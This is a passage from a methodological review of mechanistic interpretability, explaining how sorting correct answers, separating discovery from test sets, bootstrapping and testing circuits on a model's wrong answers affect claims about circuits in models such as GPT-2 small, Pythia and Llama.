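Researchers have since applied causal tracing to newer models, but often without sorting the correct answers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used 100 correctly predicted facts from CounterFact. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had the larger effect. Choe and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture. Different mixes of recall and shortcuts could also contribute, if the models got different facts right or got the same facts right in different ways. Sorting each model's correct answers by scenario would help separate these explanations.

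*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model relied on what it had stored about the subject. But it labels every correct answer a "factual association", so it would group a correct guess with a recalled fact.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked words. All four models showed an early MLP site at the subject's last token, but its effect was weaker in the diffusion models. Because causal tracing tends to give sharper results for high-confidence facts, the researchers repeated the comparison within bands of similar confidence, and the difference remained in every band. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) kept only facts for which noise changed the model's preference by a large enough margin. This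 filter probably removes some prompt-biased answers, since Saynova and colleagues found that noise in the subject affects them less. It could also remove facts that the model recalls with low confidence.

### A feature that works in one name order

The same problem appears in the indirect object task. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a 2024 forum post, describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important on average over the whole task. The feature's activity showed that it was involved only when the giver's name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave".

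If ablating a feature lowers the logit difference by 0.8 in giver-first sentences and has no effect in recipient-first ones, the average effect in a balanced sample is 0.4. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that the feature plays a moderate role throughout the task, which is wrong for every sentence. The post also describes steering experiments in which the average response rose smoothly with steering strength, while a substantial share of examples moved in the opposite direction.

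In the comments, the author recommends reporting the variance with the mean, but adds that high variance can have several causes. The author also warns against testing many groupings until one explains the variance, or deleting examples until the variance is small. Both resemble p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The post is informal, and its author had not measured how much of the variance was due to name order.

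A later study, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence that name order matters. The researchers traced a separate circuit for every indirect object prompt that a model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many connections, and signals carried along them, they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into one group for each name order. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more groups, which followed the wording of the templates, so grouping by name order would have missed the main division in that model.

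The two groups in GPT-2 small share many components and rely on the same name mover head, but that head receives different information in each group. When the giver comes first, several earlier heads mark the recipient as the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, that clue would identify the wrong person, so the name mover head relies on broader cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The division into groups does not depend on the descriptions.

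### Mixed circuits and transfer tests

A high faithfulness score can't rule out a mixture of mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads a list of boxes and their contents and has to say what one box contains. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1 8B using addition alone, box questions alone and an equal mixture of the two. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

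| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task. Its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms, but its connections do. It shares 15% of them with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. With a cruder method of estimating each connection's importance, the effect was absent in two of nine task pairs.

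Rai, Geva and Yao next looked for mixtures of mechanisms within a single task. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of name. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 held-out prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain.

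Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. Name order in GPT-2 small is one of the pairs where circuits transferred in only one direction. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits found by two search methods, one that estimates effects from gradients and one that ablates each connection directly.

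| Circuit found on | Gradients, tested on recipient first | Gradients, tested on giver first | Ablation, tested on recipient first | Ablation, tested on giver first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Giver first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The giver-first circuit works about as well on the other order as that order's own circuit does, but the other order's circuit does not work as well on the giver-first order. The giver-first circuit may contain most of what the model needs for both orders, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Failure to transfer in one direction is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both.

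The clearest failures in both directions came from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on sentences with labels, while the circuit for labels scored 0.83 on them. On sentences with names, the circuit for labels scored 0.60 and the circuit for names scored 0.73. Both gaps were well above the noise threshold of 4 percentage points. In the other two models, the circuits for names and labels also failed on each other's sentences.

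All three models answered at least 98% of both kinds of sentence correctly. A correct-only filter would therefore keep almost all the sentences, and a study that averaged over both kinds could combine two mechanisms with no sign of this in the accuracy. The high accuracy also makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the failed transfer. Difficulty is harder to rule out for other variants, such as sentences with three people, on which GPT-2 small's accuracy fell to 61%.

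### Grouping examples by their computation

Transfer tests require a researcher to guess in advance which variants might differ. Data-driven circuit discovery, the method that Rai, Geva and Yao propose, instead looks for groups in the model's own activity before extracting any circuit. In the version they tested, a researcher:

1. estimates how much each connection contributes to the model's output on each example;
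2. records, for each example, the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total contribution;
3. compresses these records to 20 numbers per example and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group similar ones;
4. finds a circuit for each group and measures its faithfulness on individual held-out examples from all the groups.

The usual workflow averages the contributions over all examples after the first step, which discards the information needed to separate them.

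Rai, Geva and Yao clustered a mixture of indirect object sentences and repeated sequences, and found a circuit for each cluster. In GPT-2 small, this gave seven clusters, each containing examples of only one task, and their circuits were faithful mainly on that task. Because any division of the data produces somewhat different circuits, they also split the examples at random and found a circuit for each random group. Those circuits worked on both tasks.

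Within a single task, the method worked less well. In all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, it mostly separated the examples of the two variants. The resulting circuits covered clearly different examples in four of those pairs, compared with two for random splits. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. The researchers also set the number of groups in advance, which someone with an unsorted sample wouldn't know. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing.

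### Sorting correct answers before averaging

These studies suggest a procedure for a researcher who has a set of correct answers and wants to describe how the model produced them:

1. Before measuring any component, list the ways the model could be right without using the mechanism of interest. For facts, these include guessing from the name, guessing from the rest of the prompt and guessing at random. For template prompts, list the differences in word order and wording too.
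2. Write a check for each, such as removing the subject or rewording the question, and apply it to every correct answer. Keep unclear cases as a separate group, since deleting them would be another filter.
3. Measure the effect of each component on every example. Report the number of examples, the mean and the spread for each group, and compare groups at similar levels of confidence.
4. Find a circuit for each group and test it on held-out examples from the others. If the circuits transfer in both directions, there is little reason to report separate mechanisms, even if their connections differ.
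5. Cluster the examples by their computation to look for divisions missing from the list, and compare the result with random splits. Test any new division on fresh examples, and report how many groupings were tried.
6. Calculate the overall average last, and give each group's share of the sample with it, because the average shifts with the mix of groups, as it did with easy and hard prompts.

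## Separating the examples that find a mechanism from those that test it

Researchers choose components, set thresholds and sort answers into groups by picking whatever looks best on some set of examples. Measuring the effect of those choices on the same examples makes it look larger than it is, even if the examples include every wrong answer.

### How reuse inflates an effect

In the earlier example of 144 attention heads with no real effect, the largest measured drop averages about 2.6 times the standard error of each measurement, but the same head's drop averages zero on fresh examples. A drop that large would be good evidence of an effect for a head chosen in advance, because any one head with no effect has less than a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding it.

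The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The largest of 2,000 chance effects averages about 3.4s. A search over connections can have 40,000 candidates, and the largest of that many chance effects averages about 4.2s. Keeping a group of components instead of only the best one reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The ten best of the 144 useless heads still show an average drop of about 1.9s.

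Real effects look too large as well. Suppose a head has a true effect of s, and the researcher reports only heads with a measured effect above 2s. The head passes that cutoff about 16% of the time, and its measured effect then averages 2.5s.

Correcting for multiple comparisons solves part of the problem. With 144 heads, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 3.6s, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But the heads that pass will still tend to look stronger than they are. If the researcher picks one head and tests it on fresh examples, the ordinary threshold of about 2s is enough and the estimate is unbiased.

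Inflation from reuse, unlike the selection gap, also shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 times as many examples, s falls to a tenth of its size, and the inflation falls with it. A very large discovery set can therefore make reuse almost harmless.

### The precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists debated this problem in 2009 over functional MRI, which records activity at tens of thousands of points in the brain. Some studies searched for points where activity correlated with a trait such as anxiety, then used the same scans to report the correlation at those points. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues called this "double dipping", and Edward Vul and colleagues argued that it produced spuriously high correlations between brain activity and personality. In a study with only 16 volunteers, the highest correlation among 1,000 independent brain regions unrelated to anxiety will typically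 be about 0.7. The remedy is to use one set of scans to choose the region and another to measure the correlation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a related mistake. Also in 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found points in its brain that appeared to respond. They deliberately did not correct for the number of points tested. The salmon study illustrates how researchers can find an effect that doesn't exist, whereas double dipping mainly exaggerates an effect's size. Both errors come from searching many noisy measurements for the largest.

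The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration on an untrained version of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed the network 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual test for significance, though the researchers didn't expect them to survive a correction. They also trained a probe to predict sentiment from the network's activity. The probe did better than chance in cross-validation, which tests it on sentences left out of its training. The activity of a network with random weights still contains some information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can use it.

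Held-out examples would therefore expose the chance correlations but not the probe. *Dead Salmons* also recommends running the whole analysis on networks with randomised weights as a control. If the trained model scores higher than each of 20 randomised versions, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper distinguishes errors due to limited data from three other failures: no available explanation fits well, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, or the measure doesn't match the claim. Testing on held-out examples addresses only the errors due to limited data. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

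### The order of work

To keep finding and testing apart, a researcher can work in this order:

1. Split before looking. Assign every prompt to a discovery, validation or test set before measuring any component. It is fine to run the unmodified model first to learn which prompts it gets wrong, and then to spread those prompts across the three sets.
2. Discover. Patch, ablate, cluster and read examples as often as necessary, using only the discovery set.
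3. Tune. Compare thresholds, circuit sizes and search methods on the validation set, and keep a count of the comparisons.
4. Freeze. Write down the components, the kind of ablation, the measure and the result that would count against the explanation.
5. Test once. Run the frozen analysis on the test set and report the result.

The validation set can't also serve as the test set, because tuning is another search for the best score. If ten thresholds give equally good circuits and their validation scores have independent errors, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Neighbouring thresholds usually give similar circuits, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it's hard to calculate how much smaller. Scoring the chosen circuit on a fresh test set avoids this inflation, so researchers don't need to calculate it.

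A researcher who changes the circuit after a disappointing test has used the test set as a second validation set, so the final test of the revised circuit needs new prompts.

### Separating names, templates and replacement values

Splitting prompts at random is often not enough when they come from templates. If "When Mary and John went to the store" is in the discovery set and "When Anna and Tom went to the store" is in the test set, the test shows only that a circuit works with new names in a familiar sentence. To find out whether it works in new sentences, the researcher has to divide the templates between the two sets before generating prompts. The same applies to names, objects and anything else that the prompts share.

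Replacement values also need their own prompts, because an average taken over the test prompts could contain traces of the names in them.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used four separate sets of prompts for these reasons. They studied the indirect object task in Pythia models early in training, when the models prefer the repeated name. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name for only 32% of prompts, so keeping only correct answers would have removed most of the behaviour they wanted to explain. They suspected that some attention heads were copying the repeated name to the output.

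| Prompts | Use |
|---|---|
| Screening set | Replace each head's output in turn, and keep the heads whose replacement helps the right name |
| Validation set | Rank the heads that passed, then freeze the list |
| Replacement set, 64 name pairs | Average each listed head's output over sentences with no repeated name |
| Evaluation set, 192 name pairs | Replace the listed heads' outputs with those averages and measure the effect |

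The replacement and evaluation sets share no names or templates. Dahiya and Blondin averaged over many names because an output copied from a single sentence could carry that sentence's name. The repeated name might then become less likely relative to the inserted one, which would make the original heads look harmful when they were not.

In the screening step, a head passed if replacing it raised, by any amount, both the right name's probability and its lead over two competitors, the repeated name and an unrelated one. A head with no effect would pass by chance between a quarter and half of the time, depending on how closely the two measures agree. In Pythia-160M, 21 of the 144 heads passed. The frozen list also has 21 heads, so the ranking removed none. Appearing on the list is therefore weak evidence about any single head, and the claim that the group hinders the right answer depends on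 the evaluation set.

| Model | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference (95% interval) | Change in lead over both competitors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, separately trained | 12 | 0.18 (0.00 to 0.36) | 0.12 (−0.07 to 0.29) |
| Pythia-160M | 21 | 0.80 (0.53 to 1.13) | 0.50 (0.21 to 0.85) |
| Pythia-410M | 17 | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39) | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.35) |
| Pythia-1B | 22 | 0.38 (0.17 to 0.64) | 0.14 (−0.06 to 0.40) |

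Replacing the heads made the right name more likely relative to the repeated one in all four models, but in the separately trained model the interval barely excluded zero, with a lower bound of 0.004. The stricter measure gave a clear result in only two models.

These intervals account for prompts built from the same template not being independent. Dahiya and Blondin resampled the templates first and then the name pairs within each template. When they resampled only the name pairs, all four intervals for the stricter measure were above zero. The evaluation prompts came from only three or four templates, so the 192 name pairs provide less information than 192 independent examples would. Even the wider intervals, from resampling both templates and name pairs, are therefore rough.

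They also used data to choose the training step, studying each model at the step where its accuracy was lowest. The lowest of many noisy values tends to be below the true value, so they picked the step for Pythia-160M on one set of names and checked it on another, which gave the same step. With both new names and new templates, the model's lowest accuracy was 34%.

### A sealed test set after repeated tuning

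Some methods use the validation set many times. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains a small set of extra weights so that a model performs a task through fewer connections. In each round, the method ranks the remaining connections, cuts up to 30% of them, and trains the extra weights to reproduce the original model's outputs. It keeps the cut only if validation accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

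Senthil Kumar applied this to four tasks in eight models, with three runs per combination, and used 2,000 training, 2,000 validation and 1,000 sealed test examples for each. The median run involved 32 decisions on the validation set, and the maximum was 52. Each decision risked accepting a harmful cut that looked harmless by chance.

The design limits this risk in two ways. It uses 2,000 examples, so the standard error at 95% accuracy is only about half a percentage point. It also requires the lower end of a confidence interval, not just the measured accuracy, to meet the threshold. On the test set, 91 of the 96 circuits were within the 5-point tolerance, and the other five missed it by a median of 0.9 points. The standard error on 1,000 examples is about 0.7 points, so those misses could easily be chance, and repeated tuning seems to have done little harm.

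The three sets share no prompts, but they use the same templates and word lists. The test therefore shows that the circuits work on new combinations of those templates and words, but not whether they would work in sentences with a different structure. Senthil Kumar also discarded an early pilot run after finding that the prompts for checking general ability overlapped with the run's test data.

The method chose its circuits without using the test set, but later analyses used that set to make further choices. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of connections in 19 small circuits, running each of the 5,952 subsets on 200 test examples, and found that eight circuits contained a smaller subset that was still accurate enough. Searching for the smallest subset that passes is also selection, and a few may have passed by luck, since the standard error on 200 examples is about 1.5 points at 95% accuracy.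 Retesting the selected subsets on new prompts could check this.

### Public and private test sets

A benchmark faces the same problem over a longer period, because many teams test on the same examples and keep the methods that score well. Mueller and colleagues therefore gave MIB two test sets. Anyone can download the public one and use it to develop a method quickly. Researchers have to upload their circuits to get a score on the private one.

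The indirect object task has 10,000 training, 10,000 validation, 1,000 public test and 1,000 private test sentences. Mueller and colleagues divided their 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four separate groups, one for each set. A circuit found on the training sentences is therefore evaluated on new names in new templates in every later set.

New names and templates made little difference to the leading method on this task. Its CPR, which rewards circuits for favouring the right answer, was 1.85 on the public set and 1.89 on the private set in GPT-2 small, and 3.20 and 3.03 in Gemma-2 2B. On the harder science questions, however, four gradient-based methods in Llama-3.1 8B had CPR scores of 0.63 to 0.98 on the public set but only 0.26 to 0.31 on the private set, where randomly chosen connections scored 0.25. Each set has 586 questions, so the drop is unlikely to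 be due to chance. But it is harder to interpret because the scores for closeness to the full model (CMD) hardly changed.

Two test sets can also be mixed up. Arad and colleagues describe the scores in their competition tables as private-set results, but the baseline scores are identical to those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. For the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, one team's CPR of 3.01 is therefore listed beside the baseline's public score of 3.20 instead of its private score of 3.03.

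Uploading is only a partial safeguard. A team that submits many versions and keeps the one with the best private score is tuning on the private set, even though it never sees the examples.

The same competition has a real example of a validation score that did not hold up. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of choosing connections and used the validation sets to pick a combination for each measure. The table shows how much their choice for CPR improved on the standard way of building a circuit.

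| Task and model | Gain on validation set | Gain on public test set |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.247 | 0.016 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.334 | 0.243 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 0.000 | −0.164 |
| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Colour questions, Gemma-2 2B | 0.104 | 0.038 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 2B | 0.088 | −0.019 |
| Average | 0.147 | 0.024 |

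The gain was smaller on the test set in all six cases, and the average gain was about a sixth of its validation value. Selection is probably not the only cause, because Nikankin and colleagues had only four combinations to choose from for this measure, and the indirect object test sentences use new names and templates. Still, reporting only the validation scores would have greatly overstated the improvement.

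### Set sizes when errors are rare

A test set can be large enough to estimate an average over all examples but still contain too few wrong answers to study. MIB's public test set has 50 colour questions, and Llama-3.1 8B answers 92% of them correctly, which leaves four wrong answers. A rate measured on four examples can have a standard error as high as 25 percentage points. On the 1,000 indirect object sentences, all four models prefer the right name to the wrong one at least 99.5% of the time, so each makes at most five errors by this measure.

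A researcher can plan the size of the validation set by dividing the number of wrong answers needed by the model's error rate. A rate measured on k wrong answers has a standard error of at most 50/√k percentage points, which is 10 points for 25 wrong answers and 5 points for 100.

| Model's accuracy | Test examples needed for 25 wrong answers | Test examples needed for 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
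| 80% | 125 | 500 |
| 95% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 2,500 | 10,000 |

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small made errors on 884 of 100,000 sentences. At that rate, a test set would need about 11,300 sentences to include 100 errors. This is an average, so a particular sample of that size may contain somewhat fewer.

Running an unmodified model takes much less compute than ablating hundreds of components, so the researcher can run the model on many sentences and do the full analysis on only some of them. Suppose the model makes about 177 errors on 20,000 generated sentences. The test set could consist of 100 of those errors and 500 randomly chosen right answers, with the remaining errors going to discovery and validation. Errors would then make up 17% of the test set instead of 0.9%. To estimate a rate for the full sample, the researcher has to weight the results for right and wrong answers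 by the model's accuracy and error rate, respectively.

If researchers can't gather more prompts, they can divide the existing ones into five parts, find a circuit on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Each prompt the model answered wrongly is then used once for testing. The five rounds usually produce five different circuits, so the average score describes the search method rather than any one circuit.

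### Resampling

A test set measures how well one circuit performs on new examples, but not whether another discovery set would have led to the same circuit. Researchers can estimate that by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the original examples, with replacement and of the same size as the original set, and rerunning the search on each. Some examples appear more than once in each new sample, and about 37% don't appear at all.

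Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. They also searched for circuits on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. In the table, overlap is defined as it was for the Pythia circuits, and disagreement is the share of examples where the circuit and the full model give different answers.

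| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Average disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new data did, which is surprising because two bootstrap samples should, in theory, differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that changes in wording affect the general mechanism less than sampling noise affects the list of connections.

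Part of the instability comes from differences between examples. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection on each input and found that its standard deviation was often about half its mean. With a faster gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 examples reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean for a connection whose standard deviation equals its mean. Strong connections should therefore be selected consistently, but those near the threshold may be included in the circuit for one sample and excluded for another.

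They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. That threshold is hard to apply to small circuits. Several of their circuits for the indirect object task in the instruction-tuned Llama had six or seven connections, and swapping a single connection in a seven-connection circuit lowers the overlap to 0.75. Low overlap also doesn't prove that the mechanism differs. The Pythia circuits that Makou and colleagues found on new samples of similar words all overlapped by less than 0.8 on average, yet most of their differences had little effect on what the circuits did. The threshold is best treated as a check on the list of connections. If a circuit falls below it, a researcher shouldn't attach much importance to any one borderline connection.

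Nikankin and colleagues were the competition team that used resampling to discard connections whose effect kept changing sign. Across ten bootstrap samples, the sign changed for 9.1% of GPT-2 small's connections on the indirect object task and 6.5% of Qwen's on the colour questions. They kept a connection only if a confidence interval for its effect lay entirely on one side of a threshold. The interval was:

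mean ± 1.96 × σ / √10

Here σ is the standard deviation of the connection's score across the ten bootstrap samples, which already estimates the standard error of the score. Dividing it by √10 therefore makes the interval about three times too narrow. With a threshold of zero, a connection with no true effect would survive the filter more than half the time. The filter removes the least stable connections, but surviving it is not evidence that a connection matters.

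On the validation sets, filtering alone raised CPR in all six combinations of task and model but worsened CMD, the distance from the full model, in four of them. For Qwen on the indirect object task, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing unstable connections and better balancing positive and negative ones made the competition circuits behave more like the full model. The balance seems to have been essential, because filtering alone often made the validation circuits behave less like the full model.

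Bootstrapping doesn't replace a test set. If a researcher scores each circuit on the bootstrap sample that produced it, each score is inflated as before. Scoring it on the 37% of examples missing from that sample avoids the inflation, provided the sample contains no near-copies of them. Neither method restores examples the researcher dropped earlier because the model answered them incorrectly.

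## Testing an explanation on the model's wrong answers

If a test set includes prompts that the model got wrong, a researcher can check whether a circuit makes the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did this for eight combinations of model and task, and found that most circuits reproduced the model's right answers much better than its errors. Other researchers have found that right and wrong answers come largely from the same components. These studies mostly measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

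### Correct agreement and error agreement

For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues compare the full model and the circuit on the same fixed list of possible answers. Whichever answer has the highest logit counts as the choice. They then calculate two percentages:

- Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers on which the circuit makes the same choice.
- Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

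In the indirect object task, the only possible answers are the two names, so when the model is wrong, a circuit that doesn't repeat its error must give the right answer. The Python documentation task has 14 possible answers. If the right one is "file" and the model chooses "key", the circuit agrees with the model only if it also chooses "key".

Zhang and colleagues tested circuits for the indirect object task on all 884 sentences that GPT-2 small got wrong out of 100,000, plus 10,000 sentences that it got right. The table gives the results when average activity replaces the ablated components, where f is the faithfulness ratio.

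| Circuit | Size | f | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, a gradient-based method | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

On the sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong, these circuits choose the right name 58–89% of the time. The errors are so rare that this disagreement barely lowers an overall score. Wang and colleagues' circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all sentences, only 0.7 points below its correct agreement. The three automated methods had a fair chance to capture the errors, because their discovery set included wrong answers and they searched for circuits that matched the model's predicted probabilities, whether or not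 the model was right.

The replacement values affect the size of the gap. When they are activity from another sentence instead of averages, Wang and colleagues' circuit has an error agreement of 40.6%, but its correct agreement falls to 91.2%. When they are constants that Zhang and colleagues trained to bring the circuit's predictions close to the model's, correct agreement is almost 100% and error agreement is only 10.0%.

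One circuit for the documentation task agrees with the model's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones under two kinds of replacement. The task's four-layer model answers 35% of prompts wrongly. With average activity as the replacement, the circuit, found with EAP-IG, agrees with 65.6% of the model's right answers and 69.4% of its wrong ones, while guessing would match about 7%. With activity from another prompt, both figures are 66.3%. The circuit still disagrees with the model on a third of prompts, and a gap of 30 points between right and wrong answers appears when the replacement is trained constants. It also scores poorly on the faithfulness ratio, f. Under average replacement, Zhang and colleagues' four documentation circuits have f values of 1.02, 0.99, 0.73 and 0.65, and their agreement on wrong answers rises as f falls, from 35.8% to 37.2%, 53.3% and 69.4%.

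Earlier work had shown that a good average can hide large disagreements between a circuit and the model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's predicted probabilities differ most from the model's. For each of three tasks, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, which supplied the replacement activity, and tested all million combinations. On their measure, where 0 means identical predictions, the indirect object circuit averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of its worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The circuit for comparing years averaged 2.09, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Some of the disagreement comes from the replacement activity rather than the original prompt. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases used the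 same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". They did not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so their results do not show whether errors are especially hard to reproduce.

### Other explanations for the gap

Circuits can match a model's wrong answers less well than its right ones even when many of the discovery examples are errors. Zhang and colleagues' discovery set for indirect objects had only 135 errors in 13,000 sentences, which might explain why those circuits missed errors. But when they searched for circuits in Gemma-2 2B on MIB's harder science questions, 430 of the 1,119 discovery examples were errors, and the circuits still matched wrong answers less well at most sizes. A circuit with 1% of the connections agreed with 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

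Giving errors more weight makes the circuit match more of the model's errors but fewer of its right answers. In a separate experiment with ACDC on indirect objects, Zhang and colleagues raised the errors' share of the total weight to 50%. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers. In 100,000 sentences with 884 errors, the reweighted circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers. A discovery set of 500 errors and 500 right answers gave a similar result, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers.

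Errors might also be hard to reproduce because the model's top two answers have almost equal logits, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that had a similar margin (the difference between the top two logits). This shrank several of the gaps between correct agreement and error agreement on the science questions. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections had a correct agreement of 80.0% overall but 46.7% on the matched right answers, which was below its error agreement of 54.9%. For Gemma on the easy questions, however, gaps of 15–21 points remained in circuits with 5–20% of the connections.

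Close calls do not explain the gap in the indirect object task, which persisted for every circuit and kind of replacement. With average activity as the replacement, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 94.9% of the matched close calls that the model got right and 14.8% of those it got wrong. It therefore chose the right name in about 85% of the model's errors on these sentences. If small inaccuracies were the only problem, the circuit should have leaned towards the wrong name in those cases.

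If a circuit favours the correct name too strongly, adding a constant to the repeated name's logit in every sentence can make the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues used this as a control. When they took replacement values from sentences the model had got wrong, the circuit matched more of the model's errors, but adding the constant reproduced at least as many and reduced agreement on correct answers by about the same amount. An increase in error agreement is therefore weak evidence for a better mechanism unless it is larger than the increase a constant can produce.

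### Restoring the missing attention heads

Zhang and colleagues next asked which missing components would make Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduce more of the model's errors. The circuit includes each of its 26 heads only at certain positions in the sentence, such as the last token or the second mention of the repeated name. The model has 144 heads and Zhang and colleagues considered 25 positions, which leaves 3,574 head-position pairs that could be added.

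They searched on 42,584 sentences containing 463 errors. At each step, they used gradients to find promising additions, ran the circuit with several combinations of them, and kept the one with the best score:

score = error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.5 points) − penalty × number of additions

They used a validation set of 17,416 sentences that shared no name pairs with the first set to choose among the resulting circuits and remove unnecessary additions. They then froze the final circuit, which had 63 additions, and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which GPT-2 small got wrong.

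Extending the circuit raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers. Random additions with a similar structure raised error agreement to between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%, so adding heads of almost any kind helps somewhat. Adding a constant to the repeated name's logit, with its size set to give the same correct agreement as the extended circuit, raised error agreement to only 20.4%.

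The extension also helped with a kind of replacement that the search had not used, in which activity from other sentences takes the place of averages. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. The loss in right answers is less certain. On a further 5,200 sentences it was 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 that the search was meant to allow. The extended circuit has more than three times as many heads and positions as the original, and it still misses 56 of the 225 errors.

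### Two ways the wrong name wins

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions produced the 137 newly matched errors and found two routes, both of which depend on how attention works. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. It copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query.

The first route runs through the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the original circuit predicts Sara, but the full model and the extended circuit predict Courtney. The added heads carry information about the object, here "a bone", which changes the output of the S-inhibition heads. This changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend more to Courtney. When Zhang and colleagues copied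 only the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name in 120 of the 137 sentences.

One experiment tested the role of the object by replacing the information that the added heads take from it with the corresponding information from a sentence about a snack. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences. When the test was repeated with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's effect therefore passes through these heads, but some takes another path. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters.

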